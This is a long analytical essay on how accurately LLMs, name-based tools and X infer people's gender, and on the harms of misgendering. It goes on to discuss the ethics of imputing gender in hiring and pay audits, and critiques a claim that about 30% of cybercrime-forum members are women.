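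This filter probably let some direct clues through. People writing in Portuguese, for example, mark their own gender when they thank someone ("obrigado" for a man, "obrigada" for a woman), and thanking a chatbot doesn't look like a self-description. Some of the model's correct guesses for Brazilian users may come from such clues.

The main result is the LLM's weighted F1 of 0.76 for gender. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 for one group, equal to twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. The weighted version averages the groups' scores according to their size. Always answering "male" would score 0.52, and a conventional classifier based on word counts, style and topics scored 0.64, so the LLM had clearly found some information about gender in the text. The full counts, calculated from the published percentages, show which groups benefited.

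| | Labelled female | Labelled male | No usable answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 181 | 165 | 14 | 360 |
| Men | 56 | 623 | 18 | 697 |

The model recognised 89% of the men and labelled 8% of them female. It recognised 50% of the women, labelled 46% of them male and gave no usable answer for the other 4%. Zaman and Garimella describe this as misreading half the women as men, which is a slight overstatement.

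Precision was nearly the same for both labels, at 76% for "female" and 79% for "male". Someone who looked only at the people labelled female would conclude that the tool was reasonably reliable, and would miss the 165 women it had labelled male.

More text hardly helped. The model was right about 73% of the users after the first 5% of their messages and 76% after all of them. Its recall for women was 46% after a quarter of the history, 51% after half and 50% at the end. One possible reason is that a woman who writes mostly about programming will keep doing so, and her later messages will add little new evidence. The comments in the Reddit and Tumblr audit were short, but that may matter less than it seems, at least for an LLM.

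To find out what the model was relying on, Zaman and Garimella sampled 600 of its explanations, 200 each for gender, age and country, and sorted them by the reasoning they contained. Four stereotypes kept coming up. The model treated technical content as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and an interest in current technology as a sign of youth. For gender, the triggers included coding, Linux, networking, cybersecurity, finance and business plans. (The model also failed to place a single one of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group.)

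Such explanations may not describe what produced the label, but the errors here fit them well, because women were almost six times as likely as men to get the wrong gender. This doesn't prove that the stereotype caused the errors, and the researchers did not test that, for instance by removing the technical messages and asking again.

The sample may also make the stereotype look more damaging than it would in a broader sample. Zaman and Garimella say Clickworker's users are younger, more fluent in English and more comfortable with technology than their countries' populations. The women are presumably more likely than most women to ask ChatGPT about code, so the model might miss fewer women in a broader sample. I expect it would miss more on a hacking forum.

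For people the model labelled correctly, the problem is exposure, because the model inferred something the deletions were meant to hide.

### Names instead of writing

Tools that guess gender from a first name make far fewer mistakes overall, but their mistakes are distributed just as unevenly. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared the output of four such tools with the gender reported in a survey by 19,924 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong about 4.6% of them.

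The tool was wrong about women 3.5 times as often as about men, or roughly 7% of women and 2% of men. It mislabelled all 139 non-binary scholars. Among Chinese scholars, it mislabelled 43% of the women and 13% of the men.

The method explains much of this. A name tool looks up the share of women among people with a given name in a reference list, such as US birth records, and usually picks the more common gender. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and gets the other 23% wrong. More data can't fix this, because the name doesn't contain the information. Chinese names written in Latin letters are probably a more extreme case, because they lose the characters that often hint at gender.

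Most earlier checks of name tools used human guesses as the correct answer, so they measured agreement about perceived gender. For example, the 2026 study *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* checked the tool genderComputer against human judgements of names and found 84% accuracy, but an initial recall of only 59% for women.

### Newer models

Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and Zaman and Garimella note that stronger commercial models might do better or might refuse to answer. Researchers published three relevant tests in 2026, but all are narrower than ideal.

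*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) draws on 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users who had stated their gender in a survey. In a side test, the researchers asked three models to guess the author's traits from a single post, which averaged 92 characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed the right gender for 69% of the posts it answered, compared with 54% for always answering "female". GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the trait. A refusal is better for the person than a wrong label, but it depends on the company's current settings and may not continue if the model or prompt changes.

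Sixty-nine per cent accuracy from a single short post is fairly impressive, given that Burger and colleagues got 75.5% from all of a user's tweets with a classifier trained for the purpose.

Gender seems to be harder to infer from a chatbot conversation. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Kimi K2.6 on 7,481 conversations in which users had mostly chosen their own topics. The model guessed each user's gender from a single conversation, with "Non-binary" as an option in the prompt. It was right 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for always giving the most common answer, and it guessed "male" too often. The researchers had turned off its step-by-step reasoning to save money, which may have reduced its accuracy.

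*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tests the newest models. Lee asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The exam question was "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The set was deliberately misleading, since the boy had written the most formal and hesitant answer. Random matching gets a third of the assignments right on average.

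| Model | Correct assignments | Average stated confidence | Boy's answer given to the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 3 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 2 of 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 22 of 42 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 25 of 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 25 of 42 |

Three of the models attributed the boy's answer to the woman more than half the time. The two least accurate models were among the most confident and the most accurate was among the least confident, so an analyst who trusted a guess because of the model's high confidence would have done badly here.

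This test used three texts, repeated many times, and Lee presents it as a case study of how models confuse formality with age. Since each label combines an age with a gender, the results can't show which of the two misled the models. They show that models of the same generation can differ greatly on identical text, so a result for one LLM is weak evidence about another.

None of these tests gave one of the latest models a long writing history from someone whose gender was known and then counted the errors for women and men separately. Such a test would show whether newer models still miss about half of the women, as Llama did. I suspect they would miss fewer, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did respectably with far less text, but nobody seems to have checked.

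### Why the errors change direction

uClassify took men for women, and Llama took women for men. It is tempting to say that one tool is biased towards women and the other towards men. But the direction of the errors depends on the text as well as on the tool.

Suppose a classifier trained on blogs gives a typical woman's blog odds of 1.5 to 1 of being written by a woman, and a typical man's blog odds of 1 to 1.5. It labels anything above even odds "female", so it gets both right. Now someone uses it on a site where everybody writes about their personal life. The extra "I" and "my" in every post multiply everyone's odds by, say, 3. The typical woman's odds rise to 4.5 to 1 and the typical man's to 2 to 1, so the classifier labels both female.

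On a programming forum, the vocabulary might instead divide everyone's odds by 4. The woman's odds fall to 0.375 and the man's to about 0.17, and the classifier labels both of them male. (All these numbers are invented.)

In all three places, the woman's odds are 2.25 times the man's. The classifier separates them equally well in each, but its cut-off at even odds only makes sense for blogs. When the kind of text changes, everyone's odds shift to the same side of the cut-off, and nearly all the errors fall on the group that belongs on the other side.

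This would explain uClassify's results, though its developers don't publish enough about it to be certain. Comments in gender-themed subreddits and posts on Tumblr are often personal, and Herring and Paolillo found that personal writing contains more of the words that such tools count as female. The same explanation would fit GenderAnalyzer's opposite mistake of labelling three women's blogs male.

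LLMs have no word list with a fixed cut-off, but their errors also seem to depend on the kind of text. Llama is more likely to guess "male" for programming questions, whoever asks them. In one audit, ChatGPT recognised men's comments more often than women's on Reddit (81% against 58%) but less often on Tumblr (26% against 45%).

LLMs also seem to default to one gender when a text contains little evidence. Most of the models that Panda and colleagues tested on neutral questions leaned towards "male", as Kimi did on real conversations. Such a default produces errors in only one direction, and it matters most when the text is short or bland.

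Analysts have no standard correction to apply, such as discounting every "female" result from uClassify. The right correction for a hacking forum depends on how its members write, and finding it takes a sample of members whose gender is known. The 5,000 examples per gender probably served partly this purpose for the Tumblr model, which had to learn where the cut-offs lay on Reddit.

### Two labels and one figure

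A tool that can answer only "male" or "female" has no right answer for non-binary people. Longer texts, better training data and a more capable model can reduce errors about women and men, but not errors about non-binary people. The same applies when an LLM could use other labels but the prompt allows only two, as in Zaman and Garimella. These errors can't be counted in that study, because its records have the same two options.

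A "neutral" or "unknown" answer has some value because it avoids the wrong label, but it doesn't recognise anyone as non-binary. Jaiswal and colleagues call Readable slightly fairer than the others because it labelled 16–18% of non-binary authors' texts neutral. But the precision figures imply that it also labelled about 15% of women's and men's comments on Reddit neutral, and about 17% of their posts on Tumblr. Readable seems to answer "neutral" when the words don't suggest either gender, which happens about equally often for everyone.

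A third label lets a tool classify non-binary people correctly, but the tool can also apply that label to people who are not non-binary. Non-binary people wrote 27% of the Reddit comments in the audit, but they were only 3.1% of the X users whom Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues surveyed. When so few users are non-binary, the retrained model, even with 90% recall, could easily be wrong most of the time it applies the label.

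Neither the Reddit and Tumblr audit nor the study of ChatGPT histories counted transgender women and men separately, so nobody knows how often text-based tools misgender them. The survey of scholars gives limited evidence about tools that use names instead. genderize.io was wrong about 57% of the 97 transgender respondents, but 92% of those errors concerned people who were also non-binary, so it mislabelled only about four or five transgender women and men. Many of the transgender women and men surveyed had presumably chosen a first name that fits their gender, but people can't choose a new writing style in the same way.

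Two tools with similarly poor overall accuracy can differ greatly in how often they mislabel men and women. On Reddit comments, uClassify scored 54% and Hacker Factor 57%, but uClassify mislabelled 87% of the men's comments and 5% of the women's, while Hacker Factor mislabelled a little under half of each.

The figure also depends on who is in the sample. Zaman and Garimella ran a second test on 212 of their Indian participants, 174 men and 38 women, and the weighted F1 for gender was 0.88, compared with 0.76 in the full group. Recall for women was 0.53, hardly better than the 0.50 in the full group. Most of the improvement came from the men, who made up 82% of this sample instead of 66% and whom the model recognised 97% of the time.

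A tool can be wrong about every member of a small group and still have high overall accuracy. Non-binary scholars were 0.7% of the people Lockhart and colleagues surveyed, so a name-based tool that misclassified all of them and no one else would be 99.3% accurate.

Researchers sometimes leave non-binary people out of overall accuracy figures. Jaiswal and colleagues compared uClassify with ChatGPT on Reddit comments, 500 each by women, men and non-binary people. They list uClassify's overall accuracy as 55.1%, but that is its average for women and men only. With non-binary people included, as in the ChatGPT figure in the same table, it falls to 36.7%.

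## What being misclassified does to people

A wrong label can upset someone badly or pass unnoticed, and error rates don't distinguish between the two. Much of the evidence on how people react comes from X, where Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues asked users whether the platform had their gender right and what they thought of it guessing. X doesn't rely on posts alone to infer gender, so the results are better evidence about how people experience being given a gender label than about inference from writing.

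### Wrong labels on X

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recruited the users in November 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their average age was 31. About 61% lived in Europe, 28% in Africa and only 5% in North America. Slightly more than half had told X their gender when they registered. The other 720 or so logged in, looked up the gender on their account and reported whether it was right.

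X was right about 90% of them, a far higher rate than the web tools had on Reddit and Tumblr. Its mistakes were concentrated in certain groups.

| Group | Users | Wrong label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 367 | 47 | 13% |
| Men | 355 | 25 | 7% |
| Straight | 457 | 24 | 5% |
| Not straight | 265 | 48 | 18% |
| Cisgender | 637 | 38 | 6% |
| Not cisgender | 86 | 34 | 40% |

The paper reports 52 wrong labels for cisgender users, but it also reports correct labels for 599 of the 637, which leaves 38 wrong. With 38, the errors add up to 72, the same total as for women and men.

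Other counts in the paper are inconsistent in ways that are harder to correct. The abstract gives 1,523 respondents and the methods section gives 1,553. The paper also compares LGBTQ+ users (here, anyone who is not straight or whose gender expression doesn't fit the binary) with everyone else. It puts 269 people in the LGBTQ+ group but counts 240 right labels and 50 wrong ones, which makes 290. It reports that 15% of the group's labels were wrong, but 50 is 17% of 290 and 19% of 269. The figure for everyone else is about 5%, so the gap is large whichever percentage is used.

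"Not cisgender" seems to be a broad category in this survey. It covers 12% of the users who checked their label, although only about 4% of all respondents described their identity as non-binary or transgender. The statistical models treat the category as a matter of gender expression, so it probably includes, for example, some women who describe their expression as masculine. Only 0.7% of all respondents, about 11 people, called themselves transgender, which is too few to show how often X mislabels transgender women and men.

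The gap between women and men is smaller than it first appears. When Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues left out users who identified as neither, the error rates fell to 8% for women and 4% for men. Those 42 users were 6% of the total but received 33 of X's 72 wrong labels. In a model that also included gender expression and sexual orientation, the difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. The difference by gender expression remained large, with the odds of a correct label about one seventh as high for users who were not cisgender as for those who were.

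The survey grew out of a pilot by Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), *A little bird told me your gender*. They collected answers from 109 Twitter users over four days in May 2020 and found that Twitter had mislabelled the gender of 19%. They suspected that Twitter tended to label gay men as women. It had mislabelled 6 of the 24 gay men, compared with 2 of the 25 straight men.

The pilot had two problems. The researchers advertised it on Twitter, which probably attracted people interested in the subject. Also, 61% of respondents didn't know whether they had ever told Twitter their gender, so some of Twitter's correct "guesses" may have been genders they had entered themselves. The 2023 survey avoided the second problem by counting errors only among people who said they had not given X a gender. It also found more errors for users who were not straight, but the difference was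 no longer clear once the statistical model included gender expression.

### What the users thought

The 2023 survey asked all respondents whether Twitter should assume their gender. About a quarter were neutral, and roughly three quarters of the rest said it should not. The survey also asked how people felt about being unable to remove their gender from Twitter, and 78% of the non-neutral answers were negative. How strongly people felt is less certain, because one published table puts 6% of the answers to the second question at the extremes of the scale and another puts 39% there.

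Users with a wrong label were more negative than others. Their odds of giving a more favourable answer were 37% lower when asked whether Twitter should guess gender and 68% lower when asked about being unable to remove the label. If 24% of the other users with an opinion approve of the guessing, which is about the share in the whole survey, the first figure implies about 17% approval among wrongly labelled users. By a similar calculation, approval of being unable to remove the label falls from 21% to about 8%.

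The evidence for the 37% figure is weaker than the paper suggests. The published estimate and its margin of error imply that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 100, not the 3 times in 1,000 the paper reports. The evidence for the 68% figure is much stronger.

Neither figure shows that the wrong label caused the bad opinion. The models controlled for sex, sexual orientation, age and use of the platform, but not gender expression. Nearly half of the mislabeled users were not cisgender, and many of them may have objected to gender guessing before they looked up their label. Some of the difference is probably a reaction to being mislabeled, but the survey can't show how much.

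The written comments are also weaker evidence of harm than they seem. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues conclude that misgendering produces "tangible and measurable harm", but the survey measured opinions rather than distress, and the comments they quote in support come mostly from people imagining how someone else would react. One respondent didn't mind being called female but thought "some people might feel hurt when the assumption is wrong".

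One complaint did come from a user whom X had wrongly listed as male. The user suspected that posts about research and politics were the reason, and asked, "is twitter implying that these are male activities and not female?" A cisgender woman could make the same complaint, since the insult is less about her identity than about what the mistake implies women talk about.

Other users objected to X guessing their gender, whether or not the guess was correct. They called it an intrusion or said it felt like profiling, and many were surprised that X assigned a gender at all.

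### Misgendered by a person or by a machine

In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham studied far fewer people in more depth. They interviewed 13 transgender people by phone about software that infers gender from faces, bodies or voices. Most participants were non-binary, and three worked in technology. They responded mainly to scenarios, such as a security camera, a robot or targeted advertising, rather than to labels they had received.

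All 13 participants expected being misgendered by a machine to be unpleasant or worse. Seven thought it would be worse than being misgendered by a person, three thought it would be about the same and three thought it would be better.

Some of the seven participants said that software would add to the misgendering they already face, which one called "death by a thousand paper cuts". Others pointed out that people can be corrected, while a program may classify someone without ever showing them the result. Several said that a computer seems objective, so its mistake would feel more authoritative. One knew that software carries its developers' biases but still found being misgendered by it worse, because many people must have worked on the product.

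Those who thought it would be the same reasoned that the designers are responsible for the mistake, as any person would be. Two of the three who preferred the machine would blame the technology, and one of them said, "Oh, this machine is stupid." The third thought the mistake would be less intentional.

Some of these worries don't apply to writing. One participant asked who could change their wrists or bone structure to satisfy a body scanner, but text tools don't measure bodies. The worry about objectivity applies at least as much to text, because a tool that prints "male, 95%" looks precise even when its percentages mean little.

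Text tools may also weaken the control that transgender people value online. Five participants said that online spaces gave them more control over how others saw them, for example through an avatar or a carefully chosen photo. But writers can't easily control the patterns that a classifier looks for in their text.

There is more evidence about misgendering by people than by software. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) cites psychological studies that link misgendering to expecting rejection, lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma. Hamidi and colleagues cite a US survey of transgender people in which 41% had attempted suicide, compared with 4.6% of the general population. Among respondents who were regularly misgendered at work, the figure was 56%.

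These are correlations. A workplace where colleagues keep misgendering someone is probably hostile in other ways too, and some of the suicide attempts may have happened before the person took the job. Repeated misgendering plausibly makes people's lives worse, but the 15-point difference doesn't measure its effect. It is even weaker evidence about the effect of a database label the person may never see.

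Researchers could separate cause from correlation by showing volunteers a right or wrong label at random and comparing their mood afterwards, although deliberately misgendering people raises its own ethical problem. The X surveys and the interviews instead collected people's own accounts of how a wrong label feels, or how they expect it to feel. These accounts are good reason to take the harm seriously, but they don't show how large or lasting it is.

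### Labels that people can't see or change

In 2020 a non-binary writer for Inverse looked up their Twitter data and found that the platform had labelled them female. At that time, users who found the setting could switch it to male or female or type in something else. In a 2025 paper, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues reported that reaching the label on a computer took five steps and a password, and that they found no way to see or change it in the mobile app.

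Correcting the label also means giving up some privacy, because a user who has chosen not to tell X their gender has to reveal it to fix the guess. European law may give people a right to have such labels corrected, but only those who know about the label can use that right.

Someone labelled by a text tool usually has even less chance to object. When the analyst from the earlier example runs a forum member's posts through a gender analyser and writes "female, 82%" in a report, the member gets no notice and has no settings page to check. If the label is wrong, the analyst won't find out, because the only person who could correct it doesn't know it exists.

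Misclassification may harm people even if they never see the label. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues warn that misclassified users may get advertisements and content that don't suit them, but they didn't check which advertisements their respondents saw. Users would also find it hard to notice the effect of a wrong label, because an advertisement for dresses could result from a gender label, an earlier search or buying a present for a sister.

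Developers of systems that infer gender from faces have proposed billboards that show cars to men and dresses to women. Keyes describes a transgender man who sees such a billboard change to dresses as he approaches. He would know that the system had classified him as a woman, and so might anyone walking beside him. Keyes suggests that advertisers look directly for interests such as cars instead of inferring gender, which would also serve women who want to buy a car.

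Platforms have little commercial reason to correct these mistakes. Advertising can be profitable even if many people see the wrong advertisement, and X mislabels a small group. The 72 wrong labels in the 2023 survey were about 5% of all respondents.

### People missing from research

Researchers who infer gender usually want to learn about a group, such as whether women get more abuse online than men, and their mistakes can change the answer. Shugars and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Categorizing the non-categorical*, using a large panel of X users matched to US voting records. They compared three sources of gender: the sex in the voter file, pronouns and gendered words in users' profiles, and the judgement of people who looked at the accounts.

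Rutgers School of Communication and Information's *Research Misidentifying Gender in Online Content May Result in Exacerbating Gendered Disparities* reports that the gender gap in attention to posts changed with how users' gender was identified. Men's posts got more attention than women's when gender was taken from the voter file, but users who listed "she/her" pronouns got more attention than those who listed "he/him". Users who listed "they/them" or mixed pronouns got the least, and the voter file can't identify them because it records only two genders.

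The reversal could have happened even if neither source mislabelled people. Users who put pronouns in their profile are self-selected, and the women among them may differ from the average woman in the voter file, for instance by being more active. Still, a researcher with only one of the sources would have published a confident answer about "women on X" that the other source contradicted.

Human judgement was no better as a standard, since users' pronouns often matched their voter registration but agreed less well with what the human coders assumed. Some users changed the gendered terms in their profile over time, so a label can go out of date. Shugars and colleagues found signs that non-binary users face particular bias online, but little research covers these users, partly because these methods so often miss them.

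Keyes found the same gap in the research that produces the tools. Of 58 papers on recognising gender from faces, published between 1995 and 2017, about 95% treated gender as binary and 72% treated it as unchangeable. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a photo labelled "female" showed "a man in a wig", apparently without considering that the person might be transgender.

Keyes also examined 12 papers that used such software, mostly to study social media. None mentioned transgender people or noted that the software could recognise only women and men. The choice of tool in effect determined who would be in each study.

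### Whether a correct guess can still be wrong

Keyes would object to a text tool that labels a transgender woman female, even though the tool hasn't misgendered her. Keyes's argument is about face recognition but doesn't depend on faces. A transgender person's gender differs from the one others assigned, so self-knowledge must count for more than outside judgement. A program that assigns gender from outside violates this principle even when its answer matches the person's own. Adding transgender people to the training data doesn't help, because the program still assigns gender, only more accurately. For Keyes, a system that includes transgender people while "non-consensually defining someone's gender" is a contradiction.

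The objection's weak point is the word "defining". Software can guess someone's gender without deciding it, just as a person can guess a stranger's age from a letter. But in Keyes's examples, the guess is given more authority. Some developers propose software at bathroom doors that alerts an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walks in, and the person then has to justify being there. The objection is strongest where somebody acts on the label without asking the person, and much weaker where the person's own word immediately replaces the guess.

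Dong and Wang largely agree with Keyes. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, which includes having other people recognise it. By this standard they consider every gender prediction, even an accurate one, illegitimate to some degree. Predicting gender treats it as something an outsider can work out, and reinforces ideas about how women and men normally look or write.

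Dong and Wang argue that an illegitimate prediction has no authority to contradict the person, but that using it can be justified if the purpose is important enough and the use goes no further than the purpose requires. They compare this to rights, where any restriction needs a justification but only an unjustified one is a violation.

Dong and Wang also separate legitimacy from validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. An oppressive state might classify people very accurately in order to mistreat them. Its measurements would be valid, but its use of them would be wrong. Dong and Wang argue that the reverse mistake is also common, and that critics sometimes take a good moral objection to gender prediction as proof that its results are useless.

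Whether inferred gender is useful for measuring discrimination depends on the kind of discrimination. Dong and Wang borrow a distinction from the writer Julia Serano between traditional sexism, which disadvantages women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who don't conform to gender norms, including transgender people. Traditional sexism often follows perceived gender. A man who harasses women in the street goes by the gender he perceives, so he may also target a non-binary person he takes for a woman. Estimates of perceived gender may therefore be a good way to measure traditional sexism, but they are a poor way to measure oppositional sexism because they hide many of the people affected.

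### An audit of hiring

A company received 1,000 job applications and never recorded the applicants' genders. An auditor suspects that the recruiters favoured men when choosing whom to interview, and considers inferring each applicant's gender from their first name. This would be imputation, since no decision about any applicant depends on the result.

Keyes would advise asking the applicants. This is the better method when it works, but many people the company rejected a year ago won't answer, and those who do may not be typical. Applicants may also not want to give personal data to a company that turned them down.

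Even if every applicant reported their gender accurately, an audit based on those answers could understate the bias, because the recruiters reacted to the gender they perceived. Suppose they invite 30% of the people they take for men and 20% of the people they take for women, but names mislead them about one in ten applicants of each gender, such as a woman called Alex whom they take for a man. They then invite 29% of the men and 21% of the women, so the audit would find a gap of 8 percentage points instead of the 10-point gap by perceived gender.

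Suppose instead that the recruiters knew everyone's gender, perhaps from a phone call, and the auditor's name tool is wrong about one applicant in ten. The true gap is 10 points, but the auditor measures 8. An auditor who knows the precision of both labels, 90% in this case, can correct the measured gap by dividing it by the sum of the two precisions minus one. Here that is 8 divided by 0.8, which gives 10. The correction works only if the tool's mistakes are unrelated to how the recruiters treated people. Real name tools also make far more mistakes about some groups, such as the Chinese scholars in the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, so one error rate for all applicants isn't enough.

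Dong and Wang accept imputation only if there is no reasonable alternative, and for hiring there may be one. Researchers can send employers otherwise identical applications under women's and men's names and count the invitations, without labelling any real person. But this tests how recruiters treat invented applicants now, so it can't show what happened to last year's 1,000 real applicants. If the company has to account for those decisions, imputation seems justified, provided the auditor reports only totals and deletes the individual labels.

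Dong and Wang also advise the auditor to ask recruiters how they read the names, since the recruiters' perception is what matters, and to keep the tool's probabilities instead of forcing every applicant into a category.

There is a precedent involving race. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and home locations and found racial disparities in car loans. Industry critics attacked the statistics, and Dong and Wang worry that declaring all imputation invalid would help companies that don't want such disparities investigated. They also concede that the same technique could be used to target individuals with advertising. Name tools are already used for both kinds of purpose, by diversity programmes as well as by marketers and political campaigns, according to *What's in a Name*, a post by the team that surveyed the scholars.

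The audit fails non-binary applicants. Suppose ten more people had applied, all non-binary, and the recruiters had rejected every one. The name tool would classify perhaps five as women and five as men, and the interview rate for each group would fall by less than half a percentage point. The auditor could report on sexism at the company without noticing that every non-binary applicant had been rejected. Keyes's objection about erasure is right here, and Dong and Wang don't dispute it. They recommend developing other methods for detecting this kind of discrimination. Until those exist, the auditor should at least say that the result covers only discrimination against people whom recruiters took for women or men.

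### An audit of pay

The case for imputing gender is much weaker if the auditor is checking whether the company pays women less. The employees still work there, so the auditor can ask them their gender or use personnel records in which they have stated it. In their examples, Dong and Wang treat self-reported gender as the right measure for wage differences and perceived gender from online photos as an invalid one. They and Keyes would probably give the auditor the same advice on pay.

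Inferring gender from employees' writing would be worse still. Suppose the company has 100 women and 100 men. Half of each group are engineers who earn $80,000, and the other half do office jobs that pay $50,000, so there is no pay gap. The auditor runs everyone's emails through a language model that treats technical content as a sign that the writer is a man, as Llama seemed to do with the ChatGPT histories. If it labels all 50 female engineers male and gets everyone else right, the audit will find average pay of $50,000 for "women" and $70,000 for "men", a false gap of $20,000.

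## How gender guesses enter cybercrime investigations

The pay audit went wrong because the tool counted technical writing as evidence that the author was a man. Cybercrime researchers apply similar tools to forums where much of the writing is technical. In Trend Micro's 2023 study, Fuentes used one to conclude that about 30% of participants in cybercriminal forums are women.

Fuentes was describing a group and did not use the labels to pursue anyone. But the study's advice is for investigators, and journalists and researchers have since drawn conclusions about criminals from the study.

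### One hundred forum accounts

Fuentes randomly selected 50 accounts from XSS, a Russian-language forum where ransomware gangs have advertised for partners, and 50 from Hackforums, an English-language forum. The XSS accounts averaged 704 posts and the Hackforums accounts 947. uClassify's Gender Analyzer labelled 15 of the XSS accounts (30%) and 18 of the Hackforums accounts (36%) as female.

Even if the tool classified every account correctly, finding 15 women in a sample of 50 accounts would be compatible with a true share of about 19% to 44%, because the sample is so small.

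The only check on the tool used ten members of the two forums who called themselves women. The tool labelled all ten female, but a tool that correctly labels only three women in four would get all ten right about one time in 18. The ten may also be unusual. According to Fuentes, some women on these forums use male pronouns to avoid harassment, and a woman who is hiding her gender probably writes differently from one who announces it.

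Fuentes did not test the tool on any men, which is a much bigger problem. A program that labelled everybody female would also have passed the test on ten women, and on Reddit this tool labelled nearly everybody female. Testing it on men need not have been difficult, because Exploit, another Russian-language forum, lets members state their gender in their profiles, although many leave the field empty.

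It is also unclear how a tool trained on blogs handled posts in Russian. Jaiswal and colleagues list English, Spanish, French and Swedish among the languages uClassify supports. Fuentes does not say whether anyone translated the XSS posts.

If the tool was given untranslated posts, it probably had no statistics for most of the words. Its labels would then depend on any English in the posts, such as product names and commands, and the 30% figure would mean very little.

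Translating a Russian text into English would cause a different problem. It removes the gendered verb endings, which are the clearest evidence of the author's gender, and adds false evidence. Russian has no articles, so the translator supplies every "the", a word that men and women have tended to use at different rates in English.

An analyst who reads Russian could look at the verb endings instead. Sentsova, Lychak and colleagues agree in *Women In Russian-Speaking Cybercrime* that the language often shows whether a writer presents as a man or a woman, but they have little confidence in counting women this way because people on these forums disguise themselves. One former hacker they interviewed often posed as a man, so a count based on grammar would presumably have missed her.

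Sentsova and colleagues conclude from known cases, interviews and their own intelligence work that women are a much smaller group than men in Russian-speaking cybercrime, but they don't give a percentage. They also quote a forum user who thought XSS had just one woman, known as lisa99, though they couldn't confirm that lisa99 was a woman. The user's count is unreliable because the user could only know about women who were open about their gender.

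### What the 30% could mean

Some of the accounts that a tool labels female belong to women it has recognised, and the rest belong to men it has mislabelled. The share of female labels is therefore:

observed share = true share × female recall + (1 − true share) × (1 − male recall)

Solving this for the true share gives a correction:

true share = (observed share + male recall − 1) ÷ (female recall + male recall − 1)

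The table applies the correction to both forums. It assumes that the tool recognises every woman, as it did in the test on ten.

| Share of men the tool recognises | True share of women on XSS (30% labelled female) | True share of women on Hackforums (36% labelled female) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 9% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 22% | 29% |
| 100% | 30% | 36% |

If the tool correctly labelled 70% of men, which would be a respectable rate for a tool of this kind, it could produce all 15 female labels on XSS with no women in the sample. It could also undercount women. If it recognised every man but only 80% of women, the true share of women on XSS would be 37.5%. Fuentes concludes that "at least 30%" of participants may be women, but the data don't set a minimum.

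The audit by Jaiswal and colleagues measured both recall figures for the same version of the tool. On Reddit comments, the tool recognised 95.1% of women and 13.4% of men. Using these figures to correct the XSS estimate gives (0.30 + 0.134 − 1) ÷ (0.951 + 0.134 − 1), or −0.566 ÷ 0.085, which is an impossible result of about −670%.

At its Reddit error rates, the tool would label 87% of accounts female on a forum with no women and 95% on a forum with only women. Correcting a result of 30% with those rates gives a negative share of women, which is impossible, so the tool's error rates on the hacking forums must have been different. That is what one would expect if technical vocabulary pushes everyone's score towards male, and it means that error rates from one site can't correct the results from another.

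If the tool is any better than chance on XSS, it can't have mislabelled many more than 30% of the men there, because the women would have pushed the total labelled female higher. Male recall was therefore probably about 70% or more. Unfortunately, this doesn't narrow the estimate of how many users are women, because the table already covers that range of recall, and the true share of women in it runs from zero to 30%.

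As a second source, Fuentes used Semrush, a marketing service that estimates the demographics of a website's visitors. Semrush estimated that women made up 41% of visitors to XSS and 40% across five English-language forums. Fuentes concedes that Trend Micro could not fully validate Semrush's methods and used the estimates mainly to compare sites.

The Semrush figures add little support to the 30%. They cover everyone who visits a forum, including people who never post, and XSS is popular with security analysts. Semrush also estimated that women made up 12% of visitors to Stack Overflow, an ordinary programming site. Hacking forums may attract more than three times that share of women, but it seems at least as likely that the estimates are flawed.

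### From forum members to criminals

Even a reliable estimate of the share of women among forum members would not be the same as their share among cybercriminals. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) studies a leaked database from the forum nulled.io, which covers nearly 300,000 users in 2015 and 2016. The researchers, two of whom work for the Dutch police, had an LLM sort about 121,000 opening posts into benign, ambiguous and criminal. They first checked the LLM against 100 posts they had labelled by hand, and it was right on about 83% of them.

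Only about a quarter of the opening posts were openly criminal. Others asked about favourite films or for feedback on a Photoshop project. About 33,000 users had started a thread, and roughly a third of them, or about 4% of all users, disclosed a crime in at least one opening post. More were presumably involved in crime, since many would be careful about what they wrote in public. But membership alone is weak evidence of whether someone is an offender.

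The difference matters for the gender figure. Suppose a forum has 700 men and 300 women, and a third of the men but only a tenth of the women commit crimes. Women would then be 30% of the members and 11% of the offenders. (These numbers are invented, and the gap could equally go the other way.)

Journalists did not always distinguish between the two groups. Infosecurity Magazine ran the headline *At Least 30% of "Cyber-Criminals" Are Women*, although the article adds "if accurate". The article also gives 40% as the Semrush figure for Hackforums, whereas Fuentes reports it for the five English-language forums together.

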